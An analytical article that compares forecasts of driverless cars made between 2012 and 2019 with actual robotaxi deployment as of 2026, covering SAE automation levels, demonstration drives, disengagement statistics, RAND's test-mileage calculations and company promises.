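# Forecasts of driverless cars and how they compare with what was deployed

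## What counts as a driverless car, and the claim this case is used to test

A driverless car operates on public roads with no person in the vehicle responsible for driving. Between about 2012 and 2019, carmakers, technology companies and analysts forecast when such cars would arrive, and most of their dates fell between 2017 and 2021. As of December 2026, driverless cars carry paying passengers as robotaxis in mapped parts of a limited number of cities. Waymo, the Alphabet company with the leading American service, paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026 after California regulators stepped in (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

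The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reviewed twenty dated forecasts that senior executives made in and around 2017. The deadlines for eighteen had passed, and Brooks found that none of those had come true. People who argue about how soon AI will transform the economy cite this episode as a case of forecasters expecting too much of AI. Whether it is one depends partly on what the forecasters meant by a car that drives itself.

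### Levels of driving automation

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. It defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5, according to which parts of the driving the system does and which a human does. Driving here means steering, changing speed, watching the road, reacting to what appears there, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing the destination.

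At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road the whole time and deals with whatever the system misses. A highway feature that keeps a car in its lane and at a steady distance from the car ahead is Level 2, however rarely the driver has to correct it. At Level 3 the driver can stop supervising but must take over when the system alerts them.

At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set limits and handles its own failures. In SAE International's example, a vehicle that operates only in a city center has an equipment failure, so it switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Nobody on board has to do anything, and a person in the driver's seat counts as a passenger and may be asleep.

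A Level 5 system can drive anywhere in its region of the world, on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled human could reasonably manage. An owner could send an empty car to bring relatives home from the airport. A Level 5 car may still pull over and wait out a flood or a whiteout, as a sensible driver would. According to Brooks, no company had claimed to have reached Level 5 as of January 2026.

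A Level 4 system's operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its makers designed it to drive itself. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. On public roads, the domain can differ from one area to another. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that before the November pause, Waymo allowed its cars onto freeways in five of its 13 American operating areas, including Phoenix.

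A geofence is the geographical part of such a domain, a boundary set on a map. In October 2026, Waymo expanded its geofences by nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), so an address without service could have it a few days later.

An automation level is a poor guide to technical difficulty unless the operating domain is also specified. SAE International points out that airport shuttles and people movers on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 vehicles for decades, and that a Level 3 feature on open roads in bad weather is far more technically demanding. A forecast of "Level 4 vehicles by 2021" that specified no domain would therefore already have been true when it was made.

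Levels also describe what a manufacturer intends a car to do, rather than what it has done. A prototype designed for Level 4 keeps that label during testing, even while an employee in the driver's seat supervises it and takes over when it errs. A company that announces it has a Level 4 car on the road may therefore have a car that still needs a supervisor.

### People who help the car

That employee, called a safety driver or safety monitor, rides in the car and can intervene, but need not sit behind the wheel. When Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of every car, and Brooks notes that the employee sometimes had to move to the driver's seat. These rides were not driverless, even when nobody was at the wheel, because the employee was there to intervene.

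Remote assistance means that staff at a distance answer a car's requests for guidance without steering it continuously. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote worker sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the system to go ahead. Remote driving means that a person at a distance brakes and steers in real time, and SAE International does not class it as automation.

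Brooks objects that remote assistance falls short of what Level 4 promised. He repeats an estimate that the cars need such help every few miles, though the companies publish no figure. The objection fails under SAE International's definitions, because the system still does all the driving while a person advises it. It is stronger as a point about cost, because a taxi company that pays staff to watch over its cars loses part of what it saves by having no drivers. Relying on remote staff can also disrupt traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. At some of them, the software sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

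The everyday term "self-driving" blurs most of these distinctions. SAE International advises against it because people use it for a car with no driver present, for a car that no human is driving, and for a car whose system does any part of the driving. According to Brooks, its popular meaning has also changed, from a car that a family could own and send wherever it liked to a taxi service like Uber without the driver. Someone who forecast self-driving cars in 2016 may have meant the family car, and the robotaxis of 2026 would not fulfil that forecast.

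### What a forecast can be about

Forecasts of driverless cars also differ in the event they are about. Some are about a first driverless ride, which requires one car that can manage one route on a day the company chooses. A successful ride establishes a demonstrated capability, meaning that the system has done the task at least once or under chosen conditions. Others are about a public service in several cities, which requires a fleet, permits, depots, support staff, and software that can handle whatever streets the customers live on. The most ambitious forecasts are about driverless cars replacing a large share of human driving. That would be deployment at scale, meaning that cars routinely do the task for the public in numbers that matter to the whole market.

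Years can separate these events, and some forecasters allowed for that. In January 2018 Brooks, whom many readers took for a pessimist, set a separate earliest date for each step. He expected the first driverless taxi service in a major American city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2021. He expected services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and in 50 of the 100 largest no earlier than 2028. He thought a taxi that could pick up and drop off anywhere within its area would come no earlier than 2032. He has since conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like that last step, eight years ahead of his date, though he counts its use of remote staff against it. At the start of 2026 he still thought his date for 50 cities was safe.

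Even "a public service" can be defined in more than one way. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* on September 2, 2026, that Waymo was gradually opening rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa to people who had signed up. Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could now hail a car. Either date could serve as the start of service in San Diego. A six-week gap hardly matters to a forecast stated in years, but some companies have limited a service to invited riders for much longer, and then the choice of date can decide whether a forecast came true.

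Driverless cars are far from replacing human driving under any definition. In September 2026, its busiest month in California, Waymo provided about 51,000 driverless rides a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*) in a state of about 39 million people.

### The claim under test

Driverless cars are supposed to contradict a two-part claim. The first part is that forecasters have repeatedly expected too little of AI. The second is that anyone forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, should therefore move the date earlier.

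*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the first part. It scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception. They were only a little too optimistic, as things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

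| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a human | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
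| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of the rank of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The FrontierMath miss is more informative because the forecast was Todd's own, and Todd was more bullish than most forecasters on the same panel. Todd had expected models to reach 97% only in 2030. The mathematics survey missed by much more, about 28 years, and its respondents had all published at leading AI conferences.

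However, these misses are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held. A single wrong guess about the trend could explain a good part of the misses in the table, and 18 months is a short period from which to infer a lasting bias.

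Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, which set out in detail how AI would advance from 2025 through 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and raised the figure to roughly 75% in a preliminary update in July. At 65%, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. But the scenario's revenue forecast was far too low. It predicted $38 billion in annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

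### What a counterexample must show

*AI 2027* is already an example of informed people expecting AI to move somewhat faster than it did. Driverless cars weigh more heavily against the claim only if people with relevant knowledge made a serious forecast about AI that named a date or size, and that forecast was not met.

Forecasts about AI include dates for software taking over the work of a driver, but not dates for electric cars or for cities closing their centers to human drivers, even though the same people often gave both in the same speech. If the software had been ready and only permits were missing, the delay would be better evidence about regulators than about AI.

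Seriousness and knowledge are harder to judge, because many of the best-known dates came from executives with cars, shares or a technology to sell. Todd already grants that company leaders are too optimistic in their forecasts. If they alone had promised driverless cars by 2020, the case would be a larger example of the same habit, and the claim about everyone else would stand. The case seriously weakens the claim only if knowledgeable people with no product to sell, such as academic engineers, independent analysts or forecasters who bet their own money, also expected too much.

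The forecast must also be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Self-driving cars by 2020" doesn't say where or in what conditions the cars would drive. On a generous reading, service in one geofenced Arizona suburb makes it true, while a strict reading requires Level 5 automation. A fair scorer decides what the forecast meant from what the forecaster said at the time, including whether they promised a ride, a service or a replacement for human drivers, before looking at what happened.

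## What demonstration drives and test miles could and could not prove

Many of the people who named dates for driverless cars between 2012 and 2019 had watched a car drive itself well, and some had ridden in one. Those drives were achievements and grew harder over the years. But a single good drive, or even a million supervised miles, shows little about how often a car will make a deadly mistake.

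### The demonstrations, 1995 to 2017

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan with automatic steering. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2015), the system steered for all but 50 of the trip's 2,850 miles. Jalopnik, which republished an account of the trip, describes the van as a salvaged Pontiac with no GPS navigation. A program found the road ahead in video images and turned the wheel to follow it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5* notes that the researchers worked the throttle and brake throughout. The van therefore did less than a Level 2 car does today.

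Pomerleau recalled in 2015 that the team had expected in 1995 to see fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, or between 2005 and 2015. He now thought commercial vehicles were still five or ten years off. The team's forecast was an early case of experts being too optimistic, though only mildly. Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public in 2020, 25 years after the drive.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, ran contests for vehicles with no human driver, but not on public roads. Its 2004 Grand Challenge was a race over about 150 miles of desert that allowed no human intervention. No team finished, and the best entry covered less than eight miles, according to *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Yurtsever, Lambert and colleagues, 2020). When DARPA repeated the contest in 2005, five teams completed the course.

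DARPA held the 2007 Urban Challenge on a closed air base in California. The vehicles had to follow traffic rules for about 60 miles while sharing the course with one another and with cars driven by professionals. Six teams finished. Yurtsever and colleagues point out that the course had no pedestrians or cyclists. Still, the field had gone from complete failure in a desert to something like town driving in under four years, and anyone who extrapolated from that progress would have expected driverless cars on ordinary streets soon afterwards.

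Google hired engineers from these contests and began its project in 2009. The company's founders set the team a target of ten routes in California, each about 100 miles long, which a car had to complete without its safety driver taking over. The team met the target in 2010, but it knew the routes beforehand and could retry a route after a failed run.

Years of ordinary testing followed. By 2015 Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with a trained operator behind the wheel. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, counts 11 crashes over that period. Two involved an injury and none involved a death.

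In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode through a neighborhood of Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Unlike on his 2012 ride in California, he had no police escort and nobody else was in the car. The car had a top speed of 25 miles per hour and drove on public streets that Google had already mapped. The public could not book a driverless trip until five years later.

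Tesla's best-known demonstration was much weaker than it looked. In October 2016 the company released a video of a car driving from a house to Tesla's offices in Palo Alto and parking itself. An opening caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that engineers had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, a feature that customers' cars did not have. He said drivers took over during practice runs, and one car hit a fence while trying to park. He also testified that Tesla meant to portray what it could build, not what customers could use. For 2016, Tesla reported 550 miles of autonomous testing to California, in which humans took over 182 times, or about once every three miles.

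A year later, Waymo, as Google's project was now called, began running minivans with nobody in the driver's seat in part of Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix with wide streets and dry weather. At first a Waymo employee rode in the back. Of all these demonstrations, this came closest to a service, because the cars made repeated trips on public roads among people who had not agreed to take part. Even three years later, in 2020, Waymo's cars drove only 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver, according to IIHS, the research institute that American car insurers fund.

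### Why a clean run says little about rare events

A company that demonstrates a car on one route can choose the streets, the hour and the weather. It can map the road in advance, rehearse, and fix whatever goes wrong in rehearsal. It also decides which run the public sees. If a car makes a mistake every ten miles on average, its chance of a clean run on a ten-mile route is about 37%. If the company makes five attempts and publishes the best one, the chance that viewers see a flawless drive is about 90%, even though the car is too unreliable for taxi work.

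Most of the drives above were more honest than that. DARPA's rules gave each team one attempt on the day, and Mahan's ride put a real passenger at risk. But even an honest run without failures sets only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. Serious accidents are so rare that a short drive will almost never include the conditions that cause them. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in 92 million miles. The average American drives about 12,000 miles a year, and at that rate would go roughly 7,500 years between fatal accidents. Waymo (2019) describes the situations that remain as ones a person might meet once in a lifetime, or never. A demonstration route can include only the few that somebody has already thought of.

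Google's 1.3 million miles have the same problem, although nobody chose them for a demonstration. At the human death rate, 0.014 deaths would be expected over that distance, so a fleet of average human drivers would have no deaths almost 99 times in 100. A fleet with ten times the human death rate would have none about 87 times in 100, and one with 100 times the rate would have none about one time in four. Google's record therefore ruled out only a catastrophically dangerous car. Kalra and Paddock report that researchers who compared Google's crashes with those of human drivers found signs that Google's cars had fewer minor collisions, but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

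### California's disengagement reports

Outsiders wanted a more consistent way to judge driverless cars than demonstrations, and California provided one for a decade. From 2014, the state required companies with testing permits to report each disengagement, a moment in testing when the human takes over from the automated system or the system hands back control. Dividing a company's test miles in a given year by its disengagements gives its average miles per disengagement. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public.

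The figures below are Waymo's, for testing with a safety driver, and each reporting year ends in November. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) gives the 2023 figures. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives those for 2025, citing state data. It is a press release from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry.

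| Reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 352,000 | about 63 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |
| 2020 | about 630,000 | 21 | about 30,000 |
| 2021 | about 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 |
| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

In 2018 the trend looked excellent, with the distance between disengagements doubling in a year. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the best rate by any manufacturer as 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 and 76 in 2019, and calls the trend promising. Waymo's distance between disengagements then fell by almost three quarters between 2020 and 2021, which the company attributed to the introduction of a new vehicle. From 2017 to 2025 the distance increased by a factor of 3.4. Over the same period Waymo went from a test program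 to a commercial taxi service in several cities, so the measure was a very poor guide to what the company could do.

Disengagement counts can make a team look worse for testing its cars in new places or teaching them new skills. Waymo argued in 2019 that disengagements in these situations are "actually a good thing" because each one exposes a fault that engineers can fix. The argument is convenient for Waymo, but it is correct. A team that drives the same quiet loop all year will report few disengagements and learn little. The measure also creates a bad incentive for safety drivers to wait a little longer before taking the wheel.

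Companies also differed in which takeovers they counted. Sometimes a safety driver took over out of caution and a simulation later indicated that the car would have coped. The Robot Report found that some companies reported such cases and others did not. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses "disengagement" for any event that ends automated driving, and says that certain California rules used the word only for safety-relevant cases. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later described its old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. If the regulator and one of the largest testers read the rule differently, the numbers filed under it cannot all have measured the same thing.

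Comparisons between companies were the least reliable. In 2023 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported no disengagements, and that October California suspended its permits. Zoox, which Amazon owns, averaged 177,602 miles per disengagement, ten times Waymo's figure, but had only four disengagements. Apple averaged about 142 miles. The Robot Report cautions that Waymo had the largest and most varied service area of the leading three. The gap between Apple and Waymo is probably large enough to be meaningful, but the one between Zoox and Waymo is not, since one or two more takeovers would have changed Zoox's average greatly. The count could show little more than a broad divide between companies. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called it "a messy statistic" but still said it separated Waymo and Cruise from the rest.

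The reports could also omit a company's best driving. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they exclude testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as everything a company does under a deployment permit, the license for a commercial service. When a company's cars become good enough to carry the public in a district, the miles they drive there can drop out of the reports, while newer, harder driving stays in. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) shows that driverless test miles in the state fell from 3.3 million in the 2023 reporting year to 553,000 in 2024. Part of the fall was due to the loss of Cruise, which had driven two million of the 2023 miles.

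In April 2026, California stopped requiring companies to report disengagements. The California DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". That explanation deserves some suspicion because it repeats the arguments of the companies the DMV regulates, which had asked for the change. Still, the replacement is probably better. Companies must now report driving system failures during tests, cars that get stuck, and hard braking, which are harder to leave out by defining them narrowly.

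### How many miles would prove a car safe

Kalra and Paddock calculated what test driving could prove if everything went perfectly. Suppose a car has a fixed chance, F, of causing a death in any given mile. Its reliability, R, is the chance of getting through a mile without a death, or 1 − F. The chance of getting through n miles without a death is then Rⁿ.

Now take a fleet that is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and let it drive n miles. If Rⁿ is small, a clean record would be a surprising stroke of luck, and an observer who sees one can conclude that the fleet is probably safer than that. The confidence, C, that the observer can claim is

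C = 1 − Rⁿ, which rearranges to n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

American roads saw 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, Rⁿ has to fall to 0.05, or one in 20. When F is this small, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and the formula becomes

n = ln(20) / 0.0000000109 = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, with about a 1 in 20 chance of none. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google had 55 test cars when they wrote, and Waymo's driverless cars came near that mileage only in 2026.

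That is the easiest case, with no deaths at all. One death would not prove the fleet worse than humans, but it would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculate the distances for two harder tests. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, since (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, it needs about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing the difference and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the rate is only 5% lower, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, because smaller differences take more deaths to detect.

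| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

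Crashes are frequent enough for a large test fleet to provide some evidence about crash rates within a few years. Deaths are too rare for this, and Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before they release a car.

The real task is harder than the calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that the human death rate is fixed and known, but that rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. It also assumes that the car stays the same throughout testing, yet developers change their code constantly. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that any such change invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. That is too strict, since a small fix to one function leaves most of the driving as it was, but nobody has a simple rule for how much of the old evidence to keep.

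In the other direction, the calculation leaves out everything known about the car except its miles. A contributor to an engineers' mailing list makes this objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Companies put a car on the road only after design reviews, simulation and track tests, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that evidence. Suppose the earlier evidence suggests the car is equally likely to be half as deadly as human drivers or twice as deadly. After 100 million miles without a death, the odds are about five to one that it is half as deadly. That is useful evidence from little more than a third of the RAND distance. But the result depends on the starting odds, which a company and its critics will not agree on.

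Neither regulators nor companies waited for 275 million miles. Waymo first took the drivers out of cars near Phoenix after about four million miles on public roads. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to run a commercial service. By the same formula, 50,000 miles without a failure rule out only a failure rate worse than one in about 17,000 miles. California therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and its operation are safe.

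The RAND result explains why the public record of the 2010s could not settle disagreements about when driverless cars would arrive. A few million miles without a death were consistent with both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. The result does not explain why the cars arrived late, because nobody made them pass the test it describes.

### The march of nines

Engineers describe reliability by counting nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, used the idea in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to explain why driverless cars had taken so long. Around 2014, a friend at Google's project had taken Karpathy on a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he came away thinking the technology was very close. He now holds that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and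 that "every single nine is the same amount of work". On that view, going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%, although the gain looks tiny.

The table works this through for reliability per mile. Its third column uses Kalra and Paddock's formula.

| Reliability per mile | Average miles between failures | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence | Something at about that level |
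|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (one nine) | 10 | about 30 | Karpathy's idea of a demonstration |
| 99% (two) | 100 | 300 | Apple's test cars, 2023: a disengagement every 142 miles |
| 99.9% (three) | 1,000 | 3,000 | Test cars of the robotaxi developer Nuro, 2025: every 646 miles |
| 99.99% (four) | 10,000 | 30,000 | Waymo's test cars, 2018: every 11,017 miles |
| 99.9999% (six) | 1 million | 3 million | Human drivers: a reported injury every 1.3 million miles |
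| 99.999999% (eight) | 100 million | 300 million | Human drivers: a death every 92 million miles |

Disengagements, injuries and deaths are different kinds of failure, so the last column is not a direct comparison of test cars with human drivers. Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Each added nine means a tenth as many failures and takes ten times as much driving to confirm. At 25 miles per hour, one car running day and night could confirm four nines in about seven weeks, but would need nearly 1,400 years to confirm eight. A small team with a few cars can therefore get through the early nines quickly and see progress every week. The best teams were roughly at this stage when forecasters began to name dates.

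The growth in test miles follows from arithmetic, but nobody has measured whether each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. Karpathy offered that rule as a summary of experience, and he was unsure how far Tesla had come, putting its progress at "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years. Later nines could take more work, because engineers have to wait longer to see each new failure and the failures have less in common. They could also take less, because a company can buy more cars and simulate more driving over time. By early 2019 Waymo had driven more than seven billion miles in simulation and about ten million on roads.

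The number of nines also depends on the unit. A car that fails once in 100 miles has two nines per mile, but it completes only about 95% of five-mile trips, which is one nine per trip. Karpathy did not say which unit he meant. A tenfold cut in failures adds one nine in either unit, so the choice has little effect on the distance between two levels, but it matters a great deal for working out how many nines are left.

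Taken literally, the rule implies a date. Tesla's two or three nines in five years works out to about two years for each. A car with one nine per mile in 2014 would need seven more to match the human death rate, which at that pace would take 12 to 17 years, until sometime between about 2026 and 2031. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix well before that, in 2020. Its 2014 car was probably better than one nine, since a car that failed every ten miles would rarely give a visitor a perfect tour of Palo Alto. Waymo also didn't need every nine at once, because it chose an easy suburb, where a given car fails less often, and its cars stopped and asked remote staff for guidance when they were unsure. Karpathy was describing the distance to a car that drives anywhere, and told Patel that this work was "not even near done".

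## Dates promised by carmakers, technology companies and analysts

Promises of self-driving cars are much older than the test cars of the 2010s. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), drawing on a book by Peter Norton, reports that General Motors promised them at the 1939 World's Fair, to arrive by 1960, and promised them again at the 1964 fair. *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future* (Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues) quotes the technology researcher Jameson Wetmore, who found that at every point in the previous 50 years someone had predicted such cars in about 20 years. Around 2012 the usual forecast shortened to about five years, so people could soon check the promises.

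### What the companies promised

Google first gave a public date, a loose one, in September 2012, when its co-founder Sergey Brin spoke at the signing of a California law that let companies test self-driving cars with a human at the wheel. Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012) reports that Brin planned for many Google employees to try the cars within a year and for the public to get the technology "several years after that". Brin also said people could "count on one hand" the years before they would experience it. Later lists of forecasts turned this remark into different deadlines. Agrawal and colleagues say Google promised cars before 2017, while Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a web page that collected such statements from the news, says Google promised them no later than 2018.

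Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) describes Urmson's motivation as making sure that his 11-year-old son would not get a driver's license in four and a half years, which meant early 2020. Urmson had said much the same in a talk, which the technology site ITPro reported under the headline *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020*, although its article treated the remark as partly a joke. Agrawal and colleagues turned his goal for his team into a forecast for the whole car market, listing a similar remark from 2014 as a prediction that self-driving cars would be ubiquitous by 2019.

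Urmson gave a more careful answer in 2016, but it got less attention. He told an audience that newspapers put the arrival of the cars anywhere from three to 30 years away, and that "honestly, it's a bit of both". Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* opens with that remark. Urmson expected the cars to come first to places with good weather and easy roads, and to reach harder places much later. This forecast matched what followed better than anything else Google said in those years.

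The table compares the main promises with what each company's own program offered at the deadline. The statements by Nissan, Toyota, Baidu and Uber come from Driverless Future. Those by BMW, Volvo and Daimler come from Emerj's *The Self-Driving Car Timeline*, which the research firm compiled from interviews and news reports. Ford's comes from its press release, reprinted in full in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016). Cruise's comes from Agrawal and colleagues, and Lyft's from an essay by its co-founder John Zimmer. A driverless car on sale to the public counts here as a public service.

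| Who and when | What they promised | Deadline | Kind of target | On offer at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Brin), September 2012 | People would be able to "experience this" | 2017 | Public service | Trial rides near Phoenix for invited families, with safety drivers |
| Nissan (Andy Palmer), August 2013 | Fully autonomous cars on sale, able to drive in city traffic without detailed maps | 2020 | Public service | A Level 2 highway system, sold in Japan |
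| Google (Urmson), July 2015 | Urmson's son would not get a license | Early 2020 | Deployment at scale | Driverless rides near Phoenix for a small invited group |
| Uber (Travis Kalanick), August 2015 | A driverless fleet, so cheap that nobody would need to own a car | 2030 | Deployment at scale | Not yet due; Uber gave up its own program in 2020 |
| Toyota, October 2015 | First models that could drive themselves on highways | 2020 | Highway feature | Nothing; a Level 2 system followed in Japan in 2021 |
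| Baidu (Andrew Ng), January 2016 | A large number of self-driving cars on the road | 2019 | Deployment at scale | Trials with safety drivers |
| BMW, July 2016 | "highly and fully automated driving into series production" | 2021 | Public service | An electric car with Level 2 features |
| Volvo (Håkan Samuelsson), July 2016 | A car that can "drive fully autonomously on the highway" | 2021 | Highway feature | Level 2 features |
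| Ford (Mark Fields), August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" for ride-hailing | 2021 | Public service | Rides through Lyft in Miami, with safety drivers |
| Lyft (John Zimmer), September 2016 | Autonomous fleets would provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Deployment at scale | A few cars run by partners, with safety drivers |
| Daimler with the supplier Bosch, April 2017 | Level 4 and Level 5 cars in cities | "the beginning of the next decade" | Public service | A Level 3 highway feature in Germany from 2022 |
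| Cruise (General Motors), 2017 | "Commercial launch at scale" in cities | 2019 | Public service | Test cars with safety drivers |

The best known promise of a first driverless ride was Tesla's, for a drive across the United States. The other companies promised a service, a product on sale or the replacement of most human driving. At the deadline, nearly all of them had test cars or driver assistance instead. Google came closest. It had driverless cars on public roads within months of Brin's date and was carrying a few passengers in them by Urmson's date.

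Some companies admitted before their deadlines that they would be late. Jim Hackett, who had replaced Fields as Ford's chief executive, said in 2019, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." Cruise postponed its launch the same year. Its chief executive, Dan Ammann, said it needed many more test miles before it could run a driverless service in San Francisco. BMW and Daimler announced joint work on Level 4 cars for 2024, three years after the date BMW had given in 2016.

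### Limited promises and unlimited headlines

Many of these companies had promised much less than the public remembers. Ford is the clearest case, because the full text of its August 16, 2016, press release survives. The release announced Ford's "intent" to have a Level 4 car operating commercially in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service in 2021. A few months later, Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, said in a television interview that the passenger would never need to take control "in a predefined area", a limit implied by Level 4.

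The Associated Press headline was *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, but Durbin (2016) explained in the report's first paragraph that the car would start in ride-hailing or ride-sharing fleets and be sold to consumers later. Three days after the event, the analyst David Alexander also wrote, in *Ford Sets a Date for Its Autonomous Vehicle Future* (Alexander, 2016), that individuals would have to wait several years after 2021 to buy one.

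Ford shares the blame for the headline. The company called the car "fully autonomous" throughout its release, and most people take those words to mean a car that can go anywhere, not a taxi confined to a few mapped neighborhoods. Ford also promised high volumes and compared the effect on society to that of its moving assembly line. According to MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*, Fields said at the press conference that anyone who had predicted such an announcement ten years earlier would have been called "crazy or nuts or both".

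Reporters also put different products under one name. In its March 2017 timeline, Quartz asked what each company meant by an autonomous vehicle. Toyota meant a car that could join a highway, change lanes and exit without the driver's help, while Nissan meant one that could get through city intersections and heavy traffic. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* reported that BMW and Volvo planned to release "driverless cars" by 2021. But Volvo's Samuelsson had described a highway option costing about $10,000 for buyers of premium cars. BMW's head of autonomous driving, Elmar Frickenstein, expected Level 3 by then and said only that Level 4 or 5 was possible.

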